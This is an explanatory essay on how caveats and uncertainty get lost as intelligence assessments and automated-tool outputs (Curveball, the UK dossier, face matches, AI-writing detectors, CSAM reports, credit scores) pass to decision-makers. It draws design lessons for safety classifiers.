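Most of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him but would not let the Americans do so. It passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for human sources, which sent out almost 100 reports based on his information between January 2000 and September 2001.

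Defense HUMINT did not try to establish whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job. But analysts could check only whether his story was consistent, technically plausible and compatible with the access he claimed. They could not find out who he was or what he wanted.

Several people did doubt him. The table follows their doubts, as the commission reconstructed them.

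| Date | Doubt | Where it went | Who did not receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him. He had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none | Informal remarks to CIA officials; an e-mail to supervisors only on February 4, 2003 | Analysts outside the CIA |
| Early 2001 | The foreign service called him "out of control" and could not find him | CIA operational messages | Analysts outside the CIA |
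| April 2002 | A second foreign service believed much of his story but thought some of his behaviour typical of fabricators | A message to the CIA, which its weapons analysts saw | Readers of the Estimate |
| Autumn 2002 | An officer of the service that handled him called him "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, according to a CIA division chief | Three CIA offices, by the division chief's account | Colin Powell, the secretary of state |
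| December 2002 | A CIA group chief argued that nobody had vetted him | An e-mail to colleagues and a heated meeting | Powell |
| January 27, 2003 | A CIA station warned that nobody had been able to verify his information | A message to headquarters | Powell |

The December meeting shows how a written summary can weaken a doubt. The group chief argued that the agency should not rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The next day, an assistant to the CIA's deputy director wrote a summary that opened with the judgement that Curveball was credible and listed five reasons. The doubts came later in the summary and included a remark that the foreign service might be "downgrading" its view of him. The assistant told the commission that he had regarded the analyst as the master of the case.

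The WMD Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when people wrote it down and as it rose through the CIA. The commission could not establish how high the doubts reached. The division chief remembered warning the deputy director in person and the director, George Tenet, by telephone on the night before Powell's speech to the United Nations, but both men denied it.

Several people assumed that someone else had the missing information. The division chief at first thought the warning was "no big deal" because he could not imagine that the case rested on one man. The head of CIA operations thought analysts should judge Curveball's reliability. Shi and colleagues describe the same risk in handoffs between software agents, where responsibility moves along with the information.

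While these doubts stayed inside the CIA, the published language grew firmer. In December 2000, analysts wrote that credible reporting from a single source "suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, but added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, they judged that Iraq continued to produce at least three agents. In September 2002, Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. Almost all the new evidence that had arrived in the meantime was further reports from Curveball.

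The Estimate did particular damage by describing Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed "credible". Its drafters apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word as a judgement of the man. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the commission found that he even influenced assessments of matters on which he claimed no inside knowledge.

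Passing on the doubts might not have changed the Estimate. The commission blamed the error chiefly on the strong assumption that Iraq had such weapons, and the CIA's analysts kept their confidence in Curveball even though they knew of most of the early warnings. But a clear warning would probably have changed what Powell told the Security Council, because he and his staff spent days removing doubtful material from his speech. The CIA first questioned Curveball directly in March 2004. He could not explain why satellite images showed a wall where he had described trailers driving in and out, and the agency withdrew his reports in May.

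### A retraction that did not reach the reports

The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, brought the Pentagon a second source who also described mobile laboratories. In May 2002, Defense HUMINT issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it electronically. Analysts therefore had to remember the notice and recognise that an unnamed source was the same man. By July they were using his information again, and it appeared in the Estimate and in Powell's speech.

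A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended both meetings where officials checked the speech. He did not object, because he did not realise that the information came from this source. Defense HUMINT later began to reissue such reports with the warning attached. In 2005, however, the agencies still had no electronic way to find which finished papers had relied on a given source, so they could correct a report but not everything people had concluded from it.

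A safety system could have the same gap. If engineers discover that a classifier wrongly flagged clinical questions for a month, removing the flags does not help the nurse if a risk score that counted them remains on her account.

### One source that looks like several

Circular reporting occurs when information from one source reaches a reader by several routes and seems to be independently confirmed. For example, an intelligence service might tell an ally about a secret laboratory. If the ally mentions the laboratory in its own bulletin without naming the source, the first service may count the bulletin as confirmation of its own claim.

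The Iraq inquiries describe looser forms of the problem. The Estimate attributed its claim about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other sources only one each. One of the others was the known fabricator, and another retracted his statement in October 2003. The commission also found that short daily articles for the president gave an impression of growing confirmation, even when they all drew on the same source.

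Agreement between governments also made Curveball seem more credible. The summary of the December meeting cited several foreign services that had judged him credible. At least some of these services were reading his reports too, so their agreement was partly another judgment of the same evidence.

Some of the supposed corroboration would have looked the same if he had been lying. Satellite images confirmed that buildings stood where he had placed them. The CIA group chief objected that this showed only that he had been there, and that he could have taken other details from public sources. An honest witness and a competent liar would both describe the buildings correctly, so the match barely supports the claim about weapons (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

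The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares agreed assessments for British ministers, took a similar step in October 2002, when it began to describe the intelligence on mobile factories as "confirmed". It did so after a single new report, which added to the earlier reports without confirming them and came from an established source quoting someone new. The Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation under Sir John Chilcot, found that most JIC members did not know how many people the information had passed through, or that the "reliable sources", who were the last to pass it on, had little first-hand knowledge.

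### From British assessment to public dossier

Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, compared the dossier with the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) assessments behind it and reported in July 2004.

The JIC had written its September 9 assessment to help with military and other contingency planning, so it made precautionary judgements. Planners deciding whether to give soldiers protective suits need to know what an enemy might have. In passages the Iraq Inquiry quotes, Butler's committee found that these judgements went into the dossier in shortened form, with separate points run together and caveats removed. The same had happened to two earlier assessments.

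Precautionary judgements had therefore become public evidence for a policy. Recording a precautionary fallback as a finding about the user is a similar mistake. Butler's committee described a general risk that worst-case estimates become the "prevailing wisdom" once their caveats are gone. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) quotes this conclusion.

Butler's committee thought that publishing the dossier with the authority of the JIC's name had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes the committee's view that the judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them, though the language may have suggested "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed. The committee did not accuse the government of inventing intelligence. Sir Richard Dearlove, former head of the Secret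 Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), told the Iraq Inquiry that he was happy with the dossier as an account of what people believed at the time.

Some of the firmness predated the dossier. The JIC had told its readers that much of the September 9 assessment rested on its own judgement. Even so, according to the Iraq Inquiry's report, Butler's committee was struck by how thin the intelligence was beneath the JIC's increasingly firm conclusions. Someone comparing only the last two documents in the chain would have missed this earlier step.

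The best-known claim in the dossier was that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Brian Jones and his section of specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff wanted the claim to be worded as "intelligence suggests" instead of "we judge", but did not ask for its removal. Senior officials considered the objection but did not act on it. They also denied the specialists access to a new and very sensitive report whose technical content the specialists could have assessed. Butler's committee accepted the need to protect the source but considered withholding the report from them wrong. SIS later withdrew the reporting behind the 45-minute claim and the foreign service's reporting on biological agents, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004).

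Small changes of wording also had large effects in the United States. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment (2004), UN inspectors had reported that if Iraq had used some missing growth medium, it could have produced about three times as much anthrax as it had admitted to. President Bush told the public that the inspectors had concluded that Iraq "had likely produced" two to four times the admitted amount. His version dropped the condition and presented an estimate of capacity as a conclusion about likely production.

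### Words for probability

In 1951, US analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped found intelligence analysis as a profession, had meant a probability of about 65%. A State Department official told Kent that he had taken the phrase to mean a much lower probability. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

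In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixing "probable" at 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" at 93%, give or take about 6. Many colleagues resisted, and the analysts who wrote the 2002 Estimate did not have to follow any such scale. A National Intelligence University paper lists that Estimate among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law on expressing uncertainty properly, and in 2007 the agencies adopted a common standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203.

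The current text dates from January 2015. It fixes seven bands:

| Term in Directive 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45% to 55% |
| Likely | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to 99% |

Later amendments, which appear in *Analytic Standards* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), left the main text in place and added duties such as annual training. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, calls for a new scale.

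Directive 203 also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For the nurse's request, an operator could record that harm is very improbable. Confidence in that estimate would be high if the operator had measured the detector's error rates on clinical questions, and low if the rates came from a benchmark with no clinical questions.

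### Grading the source and the claim

Directive 206, which ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists alongside 203, requires analysts to cite the reports they use and describe what affects each source's quality, such as access, motive and possible bias. They can also summarize how strong the evidence is as a whole and which sources matter most. In an honest summary of the evidence for the mobile factories, analysts would have written that nearly all the reports came from one man, whom no American officer had been able to question about them.

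The Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed and NATO forces still use in a revised form, grades the source and the information separately.

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
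| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Before the war, an analyst might have graded Curveball F3, meaning a source of unknown reliability with a possibly true story. The word "credible" didn't separate the source's reliability from the story's plausibility. The grading code also has gaps. It has only one letter for the source, so when an established agent passes on a stranger's claim, the report may get a B (usually reliable) that describes only the agent. Circular reporting can also lead an analyst to grade a claim 1 (confirmed by other sources), because an analyst who doesn't know the reports share an origin will see several sources that agree.

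Britain's reforms mostly changed what the reader sees. According to the UK Government, Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) assessments now include a box that sets out the extent and depth of the evidence. If the JIC cannot agree, its chairman notes the dissent on the assessment itself. The agencies have standardised their descriptions of sources, and a new team challenges draft judgements. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* adds that the box is on the same page as the main judgements, so a minister who reads the conclusions will at least see it.

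### Do readers understand the words?

Publishing a scale does not ensure that people use it. In *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested the bands of Directive 203 on 924 people. Without a guide, participants' interpretations matched the official bands 32% of the time on average. The average was 66% when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Showing the table in a separate window or a pop-up note made no substantial difference. A key at the back of a document is therefore unlikely to help much.

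Numbers may communicate probabilities just as well without words. In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (2021), David Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared words, numbers and a combination of both. Numbers, with or without words, led to closer agreement with the intended meaning than words alone, and adding words to numbers brought no benefit. Mandeep Dhami and Mandel argue in *Words or Numbers?* (2021) that intelligence agencies should switch to numbers. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that some readers misunderstand them, but think training can reduce both problems.

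Bands also discard information, as a flag does when it replaces a score. Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues examined more than 888,000 geopolitical forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) and found that rounding them to a few verbal categories consistently made them less accurate.

Readers have even more trouble keeping likelihood and confidence apart, despite a directive that separates them. For *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (2023), Irwin and Mandel asked 41 intelligence analysts and several hundred other people to turn verbal statements into numbers. A lower confidence level should widen the range around an estimate and leave its centre roughly unchanged. For both groups, it moved the centre more than it changed the width. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others also gave incoherent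 figures for "likely" and "unlikely" when they stated their best estimates and limits at different points in the session.

### Do analysts apply the Admiralty Code consistently?

Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu tested the code on professional analysts in *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (2023). In two experiments, with 25 and 27 participants, each analyst estimated the probability that information was accurate for every combination of the code's six letters and six numbers.

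When the two grades matched, as in A1 or E5, the analysts agreed fairly well. The further apart the grades were, the less the analysts agreed with one another or with their own earlier answers. This is a serious weakness, because having two grades is most useful when they differ. A single grade would not show that a reliable source had told an improbable story, or an unreliable source a plausible one.

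The experiments used small samples and measured how analysts read grades that someone else had assigned, not how consistently officers assign grades to real reports. The results still suggest that designers of a safety system should not show reviewers two separate ratings and expect them all to combine the ratings in the same way.

### How decision-makers respond

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information when they received numerical probabilities. Some officials fear the opposite, that numbers will make weak judgements look scientific and encourage reckless action. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at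 estimating. Feedback and training are therefore more important for people who estimate probabilities than for those who read the estimates.

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser split "confidence" into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Each part affected national security professionals' evaluations of decisions differently. The third is especially useful for safety screening. The system should escalate the nurse's case if reading the conversation would probably settle it, but further review only causes delay if no available information would change the estimate.

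Analysts can also hedge too much. Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The forecasts were very good at separating events that happened from those that did not. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater in forecasts that were more important to policy. An organisation that punishes only overstatement may produce warnings that are too weak.

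### What carries over to automated systems

Analysts had to decide only once whether Iraq had mobile weapons factories in 2002, so they could not measure how often their informant, Curveball, was right about such questions. They had to judge his reliability. A classifier answers nearly the same question millions of times, so its operator can measure how often it is right.

An operator who has measured how often flags are correct can state likelihood as an estimate and confidence as an interval, and doesn't need probability words. Suppose experts check 1,000 random flags and find 20 correct. The estimated share of correct flags is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. If they check only 50 and find one correct, the estimate is still 2%, but the interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. The interval serves the same purpose as "high confidence" or "low confidence" in an intelligence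 report, and a later stage can use it in calculations.

Some safety decisions are more like the analysts' problem than the classifier's. A new kind of attack has no track record, and a suspected plot by one account holder is a single event. In these cases, a rating equivalent to F or 6, meaning "cannot be judged", is better than a score that nobody has tested. The Canadian forecasts show that expert judgements on varied questions can be scored if someone records them and later checks the outcomes.

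Other lessons do not depend on measurement. A million flags can come from one source, so each result needs a record of its origin. A retraction must also reach every result that relied on the retracted one. Software can do both more reliably than an analyst working from memory, if its designers include status fields. A precautionary judgement also needs a label stating its purpose. The JIC's planning estimates lost that label on their way into the dossier.

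The British box on the front page is harder to copy. It works for a minister who reads a few assessments a week, but a reviewer with forty seconds per case doesn't have time to study a description of the evidence for every flag. That detail is worth showing her when the action is severe and cases are few, as with suspensions and reports to the police. In other cases, the software has to take the evidence into account when it chooses an action.

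## Advisory outputs that became decisions

In the Iraq case, the doubts were in messages that few people could read. The warnings about many automated tools are public, on a software company's website or in a police department's rules, yet people further along the chain still act on the output as if it were a finding. The table compares four kinds of output.

| Output | Standing it was meant to have | Where that was lost | What followed | What corrected it |
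|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | A lead to investigate | Photo line-ups and warrant applications | Arrest, sometimes months in jail | Defence lawyers, dropped charges, lawsuits |
| AI-writing score | A reason to look closer | The university's misconduct office | Zero marks, withheld results | Appeals, an ombudsman, a court |
| Report of suspected child abuse material | Apparent material, perhaps seen by nobody | The platform's ban and the police file | Closed accounts, investigations | Police who examined the context |
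| Credit score | Information for a lender | The lender's decision | A refused loan | The EU Court of Justice |

### Face matches that led to arrests

Facial recognition software turns a face into a mathematical template, compares it with the templates in a database, and returns the closest faces with a similarity score for each. The score measures how close two templates are. It isn't the probability that they belong to the same person, as ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains in a lawsuit over an arrest in Florida. The software returns the closest faces even when the culprit isn't in the database, in which case every result is wrong.

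Police departments tend to classify a facial recognition match as a lead. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined detailed records from 23 departments. In 15 of them, officers had arrested people identified by the software without having independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own department's rules. One police report called an unchecked result a "100% match".

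Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail after such an arrest, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A detective near St. Louis, investigating an assault on a security guard, had a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several names, and the detective built a case against Gatlin. The guard, who had a brain injury from the attack, remembered almost nothing. When officers showed him six photographs, he discarded Gatlin's and pointed to another man. He chose Gatlin only after an officer prompted him to imagine the men in a stocking cap.

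That choice was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint, which said only that Gatlin "has been identified". The local rules described face matches as "nonscientific" and barred officers from using them as the sole basis for a decision, but a reader of the complaint could not have known that a face match was involved. Biometric Update quotes another phrase from police paperwork that hides the source, "by utilization of investigative databases". Gatlin's public defender found a reference to facial recognition in the police report and challenged the line-up. In February 2024, a judge watched the line-up video and excluded the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

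### How a line-up repeats a match

The Florida lawsuit gives a fuller account of the handoffs. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The local police department's rules limited face matches to "strictly investigative leads". According to the complaint, the lead then passed through four steps:

1. An officer photographed a computer screen that displayed the surveillance video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.
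2. A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran a search with these or similar photographs and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon. He did not pass on the number of candidates, their scores or any warning about the image.
3. Police put Dillon's photograph in a line-up. The restaurant's manager, who had been busy during the incident, picked him and wrote that she was 100% sure.
4. The warrant application presented the match and the manager's choice as if each supported the other, and a judge signed the warrant.

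The application left out several facts suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon had also told the investigating officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county, though this is weaker evidence, since he could have travelled another way. Police arrested him nine months after the incident. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. All this is Dillon's account, and no court had ruled on it when he filed the complaint.

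The line-up added much less evidence than it seemed to. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a witness picks the real culprit out of a line-up 60% of the time. If an innocent suspect is there for a reason unrelated to his looks, such as having a car like the culprit's, she might pick him 10% of the time, which gives her choice a likelihood ratio of 6. But if software selected him from millions of faces because he looks like the culprit, she might pick him 50% of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.2. The other photographs weaken the evidence further, because police choose them to resemble the suspect rather than the man in the video.

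The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer or examiner who compared the two faces. A trained image examiner in Michigan chose Robert Williams after looking through hundreds of candidates, and Detroit police wrongly arrested him. She later testified that she had "loved" details such as the thickness of his lips. According to the complaint in Dillon's case, even professional examiners make errors about 30% of the time on simulated tasks. The task is also unusually hard when an examiner sees only the faces that the software has ranked as most similar.

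### A correct match and a wrong arrest

Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in July 2024 over a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the surveillance video, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. It showed Vernau cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500 at the same branch on the same day. He spent three days in jail. His lawyer told the Post that police had checked neither Vernau's bank accounts nor the time of the transaction.

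A more accurate algorithm would not have helped him. The match identified him as the person in the bank's clip, and the police took this to mean that he had committed the fraud, but nobody had verified that the clip showed the fraudster.

A match can also be weaker evidence against some people than others. Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people the Post identified were Black, and federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. Biometric Update notes that the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences. But a department that uses an older algorithm may receive the same score for two suspects when the evidence against one is much weaker.

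### What courts have done with face matches

A federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled in November 2026 that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Florence police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud in 2024, and that prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge saw good reason to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

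The ruling lets the lawsuit go ahead but does not decide it. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The detective denies wrongdoing. Nearly two years earlier, the Post had found four uncorroborated arrests by the same department. The local prosecutor told the newspaper that he trusted officers to use their judgment.

In August 2025, a Michigan judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the Detroit officer who arrested her for a carjacking after a facial recognition match and a line-up in which the victim picked her. The judge ruled that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

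The cases were at different stages, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. But if a victim's choice in a line-up is enough to protect an officer, police have a reason to hold a line-up even when it adds almost no evidence. Detroit addressed this in its 2024 settlement with Williams, which requires officers to collect independent evidence before they seek a warrant. According to Dillon's complaint, Detroit and Indiana also prohibit arrests based only on a face match followed by a line-up.

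In an Ohio murder case, a poorly supported facial recognition match may have been correct. Police had video of the killing and later video of a man who they thought fit the killer's description. They had the face from the later video searched in Clearview AI, a large commercial database, and received the name Qeyeon Tolbert. Futurism's *Panopticon Problems* reports that police used the result to get a warrant for his girlfriend's home, where they allegedly found further evidence. A judge excluded that evidence, and prosecutors appealed.

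Clearview's match could establish at most who the second man was. The claim that he was also the killer came from a detective. In a brief supporting the judge's decision, NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that the warrant application presented this inference as fact. If Tolbert is guilty, the prosecution may lose a sound case because of what police left out of the application. The evidence had to be strong enough when they applied for the warrant, and a later discovery could not make up for the omission.

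In one of the lawsuits still under way, Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, is seeking $10 million from the city of Fargo and a detective. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four children, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

### AI-writing scores in misconduct cases

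Universities have used a similar number to decide whether students cheated. Turnitin, known for its plagiarism checker, added a detector for AI-written text in 2023. The detector gives the percentage of a text that it classifies as AI-written. Like a 93% face match, this percentage is easy to mistake for a probability of guilt. Turnitin warns that the detector may misidentify text and should not be the "sole basis for adverse actions against a student".

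The court record in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) documents a case in which a professor and a university office each left the decision to the other. In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, received a zero for a history essay. His professor had run the essay through Turnitin, which gave it a score of 100%, and reported him to the academic integrity office. The office then wrote to Newby that the professor "has found you responsible".

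The professor was surprised. He emailed Newby that he had expected the office to consider the file and make its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student contested the claim again. The office had recorded the professor's suspicion as a finding. Newby appealed. Two days later, the officer who had issued the decision rejected the appeal and wrote that faculty reviewers had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

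In January 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. She concluded that the professor's email undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser, let one person decide both the case and the appeal, and failed to consider his evidence.

That evidence came from two other AI detectors, which had given the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The judgment does not establish that these detectors were more reliable than Turnitin. A fair panel would have known that the three detectors disagreed completely, and would have needed other evidence to decide the case, such as drafts or notes from the tutor who had helped Newby. Marber corrected the procedure but did not rule on how much weight a score of 100% deserves.

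The problem was much larger at Australian Catholic University. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents that list nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence. But emails and documents obtained by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation indicate that the university regularly relied on the score alone.

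The university also said that about half of its confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of referrals concerned AI, and none of those ended as a breach of another kind, then non-AI breaches made up at most 10% of referrals. Confirmed AI breaches were about as numerous, so they made up at most about 10% of all referrals, or one in nine of those that concerned AI. This estimate depends on internal figures that the university disputes. If they are roughly right, most students referred for using AI were never found to have done so.

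The referral itself had consequences. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" during that time, and she believes she missed out on a graduate job because of it. A student paramedic whose essay scored 84% asked for the evidence against him and got a copy of his essay without the highlighting. Officers had asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, so in practice a score that could not prove misconduct had shifted the burden of proof to the student. The university abandoned the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

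### When an answer to a flag becomes an admission

A weak flag can also change how people interpret the evidence they collect next. In England and Wales, students can take complaints to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. One case in its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) began when Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment and the university called the student to an oral examination. The student, who was not a native speaker of English, said they had looked up synonyms on Google. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) reports that the panel recorded this as a confession that AI had reworded the text.

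The oral examination added evidence because the panel heard the student explain the work, but a panel that expects an admission can find one in an ambiguous answer. The ombudsman criticised the university for not considering whether the detector was less reliable for non-native speakers. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the ombudsman upheld the complaint only in part, because the university had reasonably found that the student had also colluded with someone else.

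Something similar may have happened to Newby. His petition states that he denied using "generative" AI in the form of Grammarly, a writing assistant. The professor's report states that Newby denied that AI had written the essay but said he had used Grammarly. Grammarly can correct spelling or generate whole passages, so the statement that he used it doesn't establish what he used it for.

Another student told the OIA that the detector had flagged one of their earlier essays, and that the university had accepted at the time that no AI was involved. If the detector reacts to a student's usual style, it will probably flag that student repeatedly, and a panel may mistake the repeated error for a pattern of AI use. The OIA upheld this complaint even though the panel had also considered the substance of the essay.

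### Reports of suspected child abuse material

US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the national clearing house, once they know of it. The law does not require them to search for it, but most large platforms do. They compare files with a list of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known images, and some also use classifiers to find new ones. NCMEC passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad.

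A hash match is strong evidence that a new file shows the same thing as the original image, provided someone has examined the original and the hash is reliable. A classifier's flag is only an estimate of what a previously unseen image shows. Police therefore need to know which method produced a report and whether anyone at the platform opened the file.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open a file reported because of a hash match. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), one court treated the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as a government body or agent, so when it opened a private email, that could count as a search under the Constitution. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four email attachments because their hashes matched those of images its staff had seen before. Nobody at Google had opened Wilson's files,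 and a police officer opened them without a warrant. The appeals court ruled that the officer needed one, although two other federal appeals courts had accepted hash matches as certain enough for police to look without one.

Viewing the file does not settle every case, because a reviewer can see what a picture shows but not why it was taken. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photographs, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account even after he sent the company the police report.

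Many reports are of no use to police. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and classed 99,375 of them (48%) as not relevant under criminal law. Some of these may be correct reports of images that are legal in Germany, so the figure is not an error rate for the detectors. Irish police received 4,192 referrals in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed abuse material in about 20% of the referrals, found that 471 (11%) contained none, and kept data about people they had cleared.

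Reports can also be unusable because they lack information. NCMEC received more than one million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, Bloomberg reported in January 2026. Amazon had found the suspected material in data collected to train AI models, but it did not say where the data came from, and an NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable". Amazon said it would rather report too much than miss a case.

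Over-reporting makes sense for a company that faces penalties for failing to report and none for reporting too much. The burden falls mostly on police, who have to sort the reports, and on children whose cases are delayed as a result. Reporting harmless files can be a justified precaution, as long as police can distinguish these reports from confirmed ones.

### When a score counts as a decision

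In all these cases, the tool's maker can argue that it only provided information and that someone else made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected that defence for credit scores in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on December 7, 2023.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay a debt and sends it to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

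The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. The Court reasoned in three steps:

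1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the regulation and can include the calculation of a probability.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, which is profiling.
3. The score had a significant effect, because the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. People would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank usually could not explain a score it had not calculated.

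The Court thus assessed the score by how lenders used it, not by how SCHUFA described it. This is close to the distinction between a signal's standing and its authority, but the judges did not define "draws strongly". A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores also does not prove that lenders follow the score. If the score is accurate, a bank that examined every application independently might also refuse almost all of these applicants. Measuring the score's authority would require comparing applicants who have the same income and debts but different scores.

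After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. If that is true of a lender, the ruling may not apply to the scores it receives. A lender could also add a brief human review and argue that the score is no longer decisive, so the ruling's protection depends on whether the reviewer has the information and authority to disagree with the score.

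The Court seriously doubted that a national law on scoring provided a valid exception, but left the question to the German court. The German government proposed a new law in 2024, which lapsed when parliament was dissolved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used to reach the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

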